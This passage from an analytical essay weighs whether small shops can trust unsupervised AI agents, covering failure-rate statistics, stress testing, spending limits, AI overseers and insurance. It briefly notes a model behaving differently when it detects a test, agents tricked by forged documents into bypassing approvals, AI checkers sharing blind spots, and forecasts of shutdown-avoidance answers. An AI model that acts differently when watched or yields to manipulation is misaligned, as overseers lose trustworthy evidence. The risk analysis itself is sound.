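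If the imaginary shop is open for 3,000 hours a year, it makes four sales an hour. One failure in 234,000 sales is then one in 58,500 hours. That is about 17,000 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure in an airliner, and close to the rate allowed for a major failure.

A shop needs less reliability than an aircraft because its owner can lose only money, chose to take the risk, and can reduce it by keeping a larger reserve. Passengers have no similar way to reduce their risk. Aircraft fleets also fly far more hours than any one shop will ever be open. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

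Commercial standards are not enough when an agent can injure people. If it orders stock for a pharmacy or answers questions about nut allergies, a mistake may kill a customer, and the shop can't sensibly use its reserve or profit to decide how rare such deaths should be.

A shop owner could still use a sliding scale like the FAA's, which requires failures to be about a hundred times rarer with each step up in severity. An owner might accept a $50 mistake every week, a $500 mistake once a year and a $6,000 mistake once in 20 years. The FAA also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. In a shop, this would mean that no single decision by the agent could use up the reserve.

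### The rule of three

Whichever standard an owner chooses, the simplest way to check it is to let the agent trade and count the failures. As in the survival calculation, the chance of n sales without a failure is about e^(−pn), where p is the true failure rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the same formula for aircraft software. For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the run has to be so long that an agent with a rate of p would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a failure:

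e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

This is the rule of three. The agent needs about 3,000 sales without a failure to show that failures are rarer than one in 1,000. The table applies the rule to the imaginary shop, with the fraud figure as a rough human standard.

| Standard | Highest acceptable rate | Flawless sales needed | Time for one shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking even | 1 in 3,000 | 9,000 | 9 months |
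| No more costly than typical fraud losses | 1 in 12,000 | 36,000 | 3 years |
| Insurable for $200 a month | 1 in 60,000 | 180,000 | 15 years |
| 95% chance of lasting a year | 1 in 234,000 | 702,000 | 58 years |

A trial month of 1,000 flawless sales shows only that the agent probably fails less than once in 333 sales, and a rate of once in 333 would be nine times the break-even rate. Even an agent that fails on average once in 10,000 sales has only a 90% chance of completing such a month without a failure.

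The test also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails once in 468,000 sales is twice as reliable as the survival standard requires, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 702,000 sales without a failure. An agent would have to fail only once in about 6.7 million sales to have a 90% chance of passing. The owner could allow one failure, but the trial would then need 1.1 million sales and last 92 years.

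Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian method, which starts from what the observer believed before the test and updates it. For an observer who began with no idea of the failure rate, the chance of lasting a further time t after a flawless period t₀ is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After one flawless year, the chance of a second is therefore 50%. It takes 19 flawless years to reach a 95% chance of another. This is shorter than 58 years because the owner only wants a 95% chance of getting through next year, with all the uncertainty about the agent included, and does not need to be 95% sure that the chance is at least 95%.

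A single shop cannot collect the evidence that an agent's failure rate is acceptable in time to use it. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who is confident of very high reliability after a short test must have been nearly as confident before it. That can be reasonable if the earlier confidence has a sound basis, such as records from other shops.

### A thousand shops for three weeks

A thousand shops that together make a million sales a month would complete 702,000 in about three weeks. A bad agent would be obvious much sooner. One that failed once in 10,000 sales would probably fail within the first day. Copying an agent is also cheap, whereas Butler and Finelli note that aircraft engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of a system. But even with 10,000 copies, testing the ultra-reliable system in their example would take 114 years.

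Pooling works well for common accidents such as misread prices, if the shops use the same model and have similar customers. It works badly for losses that take more than three weeks to appear, such as those from a bad supply contract. The typical fraud in the ACFE study ran for 12 months before anyone detected it.

Testing in a thousand shops also provides no extra evidence about failures that hit them all at once. If a faulty update is likely to disable every shop once in eight years, a three-week trial covers only three weeks of that risk, however many shops take part. When a thousand shops use the same agent, a trick that works on it is worth up to a thousand times as much to a fraudster. The agent may therefore get through the trial without a loss and then attract serious attacks because many shops have adopted it.

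Littlewood and Strigini add that a system's reliability depends on where people use it. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and in 1993 they knew of no way to predict the difference. An AI agent's record in a thousand quiet shops may therefore be a poor guide to its reliability in a busy city-centre shop.

### Simulated customers and deliberate attacks

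An owner could also test the agent on simulated customers. Butler and Finelli found this hopeless for flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second, but they made an exception for systems that handle few inputs and run quickly in tests. A shop that makes four sales an hour fits this exception. If a simulated sale takes one minute, a thousand copies of the agent can complete 702,000 sales in about 12 hours.

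The difficulty is knowing whether the simulation resembles a real shop. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* after cheap computing had made very long tests possible. They observed that test length then matters less, and that the main doubts are about the test itself, including whether it judges the results correctly. A program can easily flag a laptop sold for $100 as a mistake, but it may miss a bad contract. Some models also detect that they are in a simulation, as Claude Fable 5.2 did on Vending-Bench, and may act more carefully there than in a real shop.

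Deliberate attacks can test an agent's resistance to fraud faster than ordinary trading can. Suppose a shop faces six serious fraud attempts a year. It will have a 95% chance of getting through the year without a loss if each attempt has at most a one-in-117 chance of success. By the rule of three, the agent would have to resist 351 attempts in a row to show this. That would take six months if testers made two attempts a day, but 58 years in ordinary trading.

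This is the most useful shortcut for a small business, but it assumes that the testers are as inventive as real criminals and that the number of attempts stays low. If word spread and the shop faced 60 attempts a year, the agent would have to resist about 3,500 attempts in the test.

In other fields, engineers can infer more from a stress test. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold one, because load is a single quantity and a smaller load is always easier to bear. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such quantity, and that its failures come from particular, unexpected combinations of events. An agent might reject forged board minutes and then believe a simple lie about a discount. Littlewood and Strigini regard stress testing mainly as a way to find faults to fix, and less as a measure of reliability.

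### Forecasting failures from near misses

A normal test records only whether the agent failed, so an agent that nearly agreed to a terrible deal gets the same score as one that never came close. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used these near misses by measuring how likely each request was to produce a bad answer, even if the model usually refused it. One way to do this is to send the same request hundreds of times and count the bad answers.

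They then extrapolated from the riskiest requests using extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods. Q(n) is defined so that only one request in n has at least that chance of getting a bad answer. In their data, ln(1/Q(n)) usually shrank by about the same percentage each time n grew tenfold.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 customer requests to a shop's AI agent has a 0.01% chance of getting a ruinous discount, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. If Q is that chance, ln(1/Q) has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests, it reaches 3.9 at 100,000 requests, so the riskiest of them would work about 2% of the time. A fraudster who found that request and repeated it 100 times would have an 87% chance of getting the discount. A tester could make this forecast from 1,000 requests without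 having seen one that works that often.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, and on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% were within a factor of ten, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. The method worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

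A forecast that could be off by a factor of ten is accurate enough to reject a bad agent but not to approve a good one. If the forecast was one failure in 234,000 sales but the true rate was one in 23,400, the shop's chance of lasting a year would be 60% instead of 95%. The study also did not involve agents handling money over long conversations.

In their forecasts, Jones and colleagues assume that future requests will resemble the tested ones. They did not examine what happens when requests change, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. They suggest repeating the measurements on real requests while a system is in use. A shop could do this every week, and a rise in the riskiest scores would warn the owner before a loss occurred. But these checks would not help against a new trick that worked the first time someone used it.

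### What a new model does to the evidence

All these methods produce evidence about one version of an agent, and developers replace their models often. Claude Opus 5 was Anthropic's fourth new model in two months. Even a three-week trial uses a noticeable part of the time before the next release.

Evidence about the old version applies only partly to the new one. Littlewood and Strigini found the same problem with repairs to ordinary software, because a bad repair can introduce a new fault that could do any amount of harm. They saw no way to regain full confidence except another long run without failures. Knight's software had contained its defect for seven years before the new code triggered it, and nobody could have predicted the loss from the record of those years.

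A developer's good reputation does not help as much as one might expect. If somebody starts with no view about a developer and its last n products all met the standard, the chance that the next one will is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After five successes, the probability that the sixth model is good enough is 6/7, or 86%, which leaves a one-in-seven chance that it is not. This assumes that the models are similar, which may be too optimistic for AI models that differ in training as well as size.

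Fixing each failure as it happens gives diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a military-style command and control system in which engineers repaired faults as they found them. After 40 failures, the system had been tested for 22 times as long as it could then run, on average, before failing. After 130 failures, it had been tested for 70 times as long. The frequent faults had shown up early, so the remaining ones were rare. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

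Aviation does not prove its one-in-a-billion figure by testing either. The FAA accepts that exhaustive tests of complex systems may be impossible, and it lets manufacturers rely partly on strict design and checking procedures. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that there was still little hard evidence of how much these procedures improve reliability. The procedures also require engineers to write down everything a system must do and verify that the design does it, which is difficult with a language model that learned its behaviour from examples.

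An owner could avoid some of these problems by keeping a version with a good record for as long as the developer offers it. That record would remain useful evidence about accidents, because the agent will misread prices about as often next year as it did this year. Keeping the same version helps less against fraud, since criminals get more time to study it.

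## Can spending limits, second checks and insurance make up for an unreliable agent?

An owner who cannot show that an agent rarely makes ruinous mistakes can still reduce what those mistakes cost, or insure against them. Limiting how much money the agent can access can protect the imaginary shop about as well as using an agent that fails one-twentieth as often. But the limit works only for losses that involve a payment, and insurers are still deciding how much of the other losses they will cover.

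### Spending limits

The shop makes 1,000 sales a month with a $2 margin on each. Without a spending limit, each failure costs it $6,000, so it breaks even at one failure in 3,000 sales. If the bank refuses any payment above $200, a bad payment costs at most $200, and the shop breaks even at one failure in 100 sales. With this limit, an agent that fails once in 1,000 sales earns the shop $1,800 a month on average, the same as an agent that fails once in 30,000 sales without the limit.

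The limit applies to each payment, so it does not stop the agent from making many bad ones. Sixteen payments of $200 would exceed the reserve, and a fraudster who found a trick that works could get that many in an afternoon. In the newsroom trial, the second version of the agent could spend up to $80 on a purchase without asking, so thirteen purchases at that price would have used up its whole $1,000.

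A limit on total spending is safer. Finder reports that the broker Robinhood makes customers give a trading agent its own, separately funded account. If the shop pays $8 for each item, it needs about $1,850 of stock a week. Its owner could likewise put $2,000 into the agent's account every Monday and have customers pay into a different one. The agent could then lose at most $2,000 a week through payments.

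If the agent still fails once in 10,000 sales, the limit raises the shop's chance of lasting a year from 30% to about 94%. The shop can now survive one loss, and closes only if a second follows within about two weeks. The main drawback is that smaller orders may miss bulk discounts. Failures now cost an average of 20 cents a sale instead of 60, so the limit saves money unless it raises the price of stock by more than 40 cents an item. The business is still unsupervised, because nobody reviews individual decisions.

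These figures assume that the shop can lose money only by paying it out. The agent that sold $50,000 of store credit made no payment. An agent that sets every price to zero gives away stock the shop has already bought, and a two-year supply contract may begin with a payment of only $500. If half of the agent's failures took these forms and still cost $6,000 each, the shop's chance of lasting the year would be about 54%.

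Each of these gaps needs its own limit. The till can reject prices below cost, although the agent then can't sell sandwiches at a loss on their last day. Software can also cap the total store credit that customers hold. The owner could tell suppliers in writing that only a person can sign long contracts. Telling only the agent may not be enough, because a supplier who reasonably relied on the agent could still hold the shop to the deal.

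A payment can also be within the limit and still be a mistake. *An AI Agent Can Pass Every Check And Still Make A Payment* (Hinton, 2026) describes a product from the London company Shufti that links an agent to a verified owner and compares each action with what that owner has approved. Shufti's head of product development gave the example of an agent that can pay up to $5,000 and passes every check when it sends $4,000 that its owner never meant to spend. That payment would also exceed the imaginary shop's reserve, so the owner should set the limit by what the shop can afford to lose, even if a higher limit would be more convenient.

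### A person who approves purchases

Anthropic gave its shop agent no way to pay, so that it had to go to a person before every purchase. Andon Labs said in 2025 that it would keep a person involved in high-stakes actions until it was certain that its models and controls could withstand attempts to trick them.

The cost depends on how much the person has to read. At $20 an hour, a minute of an owner's time costs 33 cents. Spending one minute on each sale would cost the shop $333 a month, a sixth of its margin, and six minutes would use up the margin. Checking supplier orders is much cheaper. If the agent buys its $8,000 of monthly stock in $200 orders, there are 40 to check. At three minutes each, they take two hours and cost $40.

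Checking pays for itself on average when

c < d × p × L

where c is the cost of checking per sale, d is the share of failures the checker catches, p is the failure rate and L is the loss. If the owner catches nine failures in ten, the right-hand side is 0.9 × $6,000 / 10,000, or 54 cents. Reading the supplier orders costs 4 cents a sale, so it is a bargain if the failures show up in those orders. The shop's chance of lasting a year would rise to 89%.

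However, the approver may catch fewer than nine in ten bad orders. A bad order would arrive roughly once every ten months, among about 400 good ones, and it is hard to read the 400th order as carefully as the first. The approver also needs a reason to refuse, which the journalist in the newsroom trial lacked.

The payment system also has to enforce the approval. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, describes a scenario from the insurer Cowbell in which an agent misreads which invoices a person has approved. It pays some invoices twice and pays others for cancelled orders. One supplier then goes into liquidation, so the business cannot recover all the money. If the owner had to approve each payment with the bank before it was released, the agent's misreading could not cause an unapproved payment.

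A shop where a person approves every purchase is supervised, at least in its buying. Spending two hours a month on this may be reasonable for a small shop. But if a business's agent makes 50 decisions a day, reviewing them all at two minutes each would take 50 hours a month and cost $1,000, half the imaginary shop's margin.

### Procedures and records

Written procedures take less of the owner's time. One of Anthropic's most effective changes was to make the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Anthropic compares such procedures to an institutional memory that helps employees avoid common mistakes. Anthropic also gave the agent a customer database for tracking orders and deliveries, and a tool for setting itself reminders.

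Procedures make failures rarer but do not limit how much each one costs. If they halved the failure rate, the imaginary shop's chance of lasting a year would rise from 30% to 55%. They would also drive away some customers, since Anthropic's agent quoted higher prices and longer waits once it checked. Losing 5% of sales would cost the shop $100 of margin a month, but halving the failures would save it about $300 a month on average, so the procedures would still be worthwhile.

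Each procedure also covers only part of a deal. The office agent could take payment before ordering, which protects a shop from customers who never pay. But the imaginary shop had already collected $100 for each laptop when it bought the laptops for $500 each, so it also needed a price check.

Anthropic put its procedure in the agent's instructions, so the agent could in principle skip the procedure, either on its own or because a customer persuaded it to. Software that won't send a quote until the agent has entered the supplier's price is more dependable and still lets the business run unsupervised.

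### A second AI as manager

An AI manager may not reduce an agent's losses, even if it is a cheap way to get a second opinion on every decision. Anthropic gave the AI manager, or "CEO", of its office shop a tool for setting the shop agent's goals, such as making no sales at a loss. The manager also told the agent to get its approval for all financial decisions. Discounts and giveaways then fell, but refunds and store credits rose. Refunding a $10 item costs as much as five $2 discounts, so fewer discounts did not necessarily mean smaller losses. Anthropic thinks the shop may have begun to make money "in spite of the CEO".

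The manager approved about 89% of the shop agent's requests to treat customers leniently. Many were probably harmless. But if the manager also approved 89% of ruinous decisions, it would raise the imaginary shop's chance of lasting a year only from 30% to 34%.

A checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the agent it checks. Suppose it misses one bad decision in ten, whatever the agent got wrong. The failure rate falls from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and the shop has an 89% chance of lasting the year. Now suppose half of the agent's failures come from stories or assumptions that the checker always accepts too, and it still misses a tenth of the others. It then misses 55% of all the failures, and the shop's chance of lasting the year is only 52%.

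Anthropic's manager and shop agent ran on the same model and so had the same training. A customer's story that sounds plausible to one is likely to sound plausible to the other, and both may overlook the same law, such as the ban on onion futures. Working under similar conditions can also cause both to fail. To Vima, which republished the Wall Street Journal's account of the newsroom trial, reports that Anthropic and Andon Labs suspected the agent lost track of its goals because its context window was full. A manager that follows the same long conversations can have the same problem.

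Two agents can also influence each other when they talk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it to be fake. They then agreed with each other without verifying this independently, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing.

The forged board minutes in the newsroom trial exposed another weakness, because they claimed to suspend the manager's "approval authorities" as well as all profit-making. If a customer can persuade the manager that it no longer has the power to refuse, the customer does not need to win an argument about prices. Software that blocks sales below cost cannot be persuaded in this way, as long as neither agent can switch it off.

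Andon Labs has also tried a more detached checker. Its oversight agents read short, overlapping stretches of the shop agents' messages and report obvious misbehaviour to the company's staff. Reading only short stretches keeps the cost down, but the oversight agents often cannot tell whether a shop agent is telling the truth. Andon Labs therefore has a reasoning model read longer records from time to time, though this review may find a problem only after the money has been lost.

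A second check might work better if it used a different model from the agent's and saw the order, the cost and the bank balance, but not the customer's arguments. Nobody has published a trial in a real shop that compares such a checker with one built on the agent's own model.

### What ordinary policies leave out

Most insurers wrote their business policies without AI in mind. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that these policies covered many AI losses because they didn't exclude them, which lawyers call "silent AI". Trout and colleagues estimate that such coverage accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026.

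In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the broadest one removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims from general liability policies. That cover would not have paid for laptops that an agent sold too cheaply, so the exclusion makes little difference to most trading losses. It could matter a great deal if an agent invented a fire safety report and a fire followed.

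The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further by excluding "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. A founder of Testudo, a company preparing to sell cover for the resulting gap, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt Verisk's exclusions immediately. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that insurers were filing more AI exclusions, but that nobody would know how widely they applied them until customers renewed their policies. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), the risk specialist Erin Kenneally warns that many companies have already lost cover for AI. Her company also sells to this market, supplying insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk.

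Cyber insurance is closer to what an owner needs because it can pay for restoring systems and for lost business. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found in August that most cyber insurers were clarifying their policies rather than adding exclusions. However, most cyber policies are written for security breaches. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* calls this "the PocketOS problem", because when an agent deletes records with a valid password, there is no intruder, so the owner may have no valid claim. It adds that a $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 for a loss involving AI.

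Some insurers are also discussing exclusions for costly decisions by agents that are working as designed. An agent that orders 3,000 rubber gloves for a small café arguably fits that description. Investor protection has a similar gap. The US scheme that compensates customers when a broker fails covers up to $500,000 of missing assets but, according to Finder, not a trade that an agent made against its owner's wishes.

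### Insurance made for AI

Several companies now sell insurance policies written specifically for AI. Of these, Armilla and AIUC have the highest published limits. Cowbell and HSB, which is part of the reinsurer Munich Re, aim at small businesses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 26 insurance products and exclusions, is the source for the Armilla and AIUC limits.

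| Insurer | Losses covered | Published limit | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowbell | The business's own losses and claims by others | None given at launch | Cowbell assesses how the business monitors and controls its agents |
| HSB | Claims by others for injury, damage or advertising harm | Partner insurers can approve up to $100,000 themselves | Available only through partner insurers |
| Armilla | Liability for AI errors | $25 million | Armilla raised the limit in January 2026 |
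| AIUC | Harm caused by AI agents | $50 million | The business needs an audit against AIUC's own standard |

IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses* reports that HSB covers only claims by other people, so its policy would not have paid for the metal cubes or the free PlayStation. According to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*, partner insurers add the coverage to their own policies, subject to regulators' approval. HSB says it fills the gap created by Verisk's exclusions.

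Cowbell's policy, launched in November 2026, comes closest to covering a shop's rare large losses. It may cover money an agent loses because someone manipulated it, it acted without a required approval, or a control failed. The MacBook fraud would fit that description. Coverage is less certain for a terrible deal that involved no fraud. An agent that is free to set any price does not exceed its authority by charging $1, although Cowbell might count the price as an inaccurate output. Clear limits may therefore help a shop make a claim as well as prevent losses, because the shop can more easily show that the agent broke them.

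Bacudo gives no premium for Cowbell's policy, and Fortune (2025) says only that AIUC's prices depend on how safe the system is. The imaginary shop would be expensive to insure because the agent's failures lose it an average of $600 a month. If an insurer charged twice the expected payout, the premium would be $1,200 a month, or 60% of the margin. If the owner limited the agent's account to $2,000 and all the losses went through that account, the premium would fall to $400.

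Insurers can also advertise broader cover than their policies provide. Leung and colleagues compared the 26 products with 55 AI threats and found 461 combinations on which an insurer had taken a public position. In 53% of these, the insurer appeared to offer cover. The researchers based this figure on public descriptions, including marketing, and warn that it would be much lower if they had read the contracts.

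An insurer may also take time to pay a valid claim. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* predicts disputes in which a business blames the developer of its agent and the developer replies that the business set it up wrongly. A shop with $3,000 in the bank could close before such a dispute is settled, so an insured business still needs a reserve.

Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026) reports that the start-up Harbor wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk. Harbor would lose money whenever its monitoring failed, so it would have a stronger reason to be careful than an auditor who is paid either way. If the monitoring is automatic, the business would still run without human supervision.

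### Why shared failures are hard to price

Like the owner of a chain, an insurer faces the risk that agents built on the same model will fail together. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. Several of the report's contributors, including its lead author, work for AIUC, which would benefit from a larger insurance market, but insurers without that interest also worry about agents failing together.

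An insurer that covers 1,000 of the imaginary shops, each with a very good agent that fails once in 234,000 sales, should expect about 51 claims a year, costing $308,000 in total. If it charges twice that, it collects $615,000 and would hardly ever lose money, provided the agents fail independently of one another.

Now suppose that one failure in ten comes from a fault that hits every shop at once. The average cost is the same, but about once in 200 years the insurer has to pay $6 million, nearly ten years of premiums, in a single week. It has to keep that money available all the time. If investors want 8% a year for providing it, the insurer pays $480,000 a year, or $40 a month per shop, which is more than the average of $26 a month that each shop's failures cost.

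The insurer also can't check the 200-year figure. Businesses have used these agents for only a few years, so a shared failure that happened once in 20 years would leave the same clean record so far. Trout and colleagues add that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, so even good claims data soon describes agents that nobody uses any more. They suggest that insurers base prices more on repeated tests of each customer's agent.

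For now, they recommend that insurers exclude losses they cannot yet insure, such as those caused by a failure at the company that supplies the model. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers such a failure when it affects many insurers' customers at once. One shop's claim might still succeed, depending on the wording of its policy. But the owner of a chain should not count on insurance if a faulty update makes every shop sell at a loss.

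### Who pays when a small company fails

A shop owner can also limit personal losses by trading through a limited company. Owners of such companies normally lose only what they put in, so after a $6,000 failure the company's creditors bear whatever the $3,000 reserve does not cover.

This makes an unreliable agent look better to the owner than it is. Suppose the agent fails once in 2,000 sales, which is worse than the ordinary break-even rate. On average, the owner withdraws $4,000 of margin before the first failure and then loses the $3,000 reserve, ending up $1,000 ahead. The creditors lose $3,000. An owner who could start a new company after each failure would break even at one failure in 1,500 sales, while the owner and creditors together would break even at one in 3,000.

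The creditors may include a supplier who delivered on credit and customers who hold store credit or have paid for goods that never arrived. They are usually paid after lenders who have a claim on the company's property. Banks and landlords often ask the owner for a personal guarantee, which removes much of the benefit of limited liability. Courts can also make owners pay in exceptional cases, such as fraud, and a sole trader has no limited liability at all.

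Suppliers who know that an agent runs the shop and that the shop has little money can ask for payment in advance, but a customer who becomes ill after an agent gives wrong advice about allergies has had no chance to negotiate. Compulsory liability insurance would help that customer and make the owner pay for the risk through the premium. But a policy like HSB's would not pay the supplier's invoice or replace the store credit.
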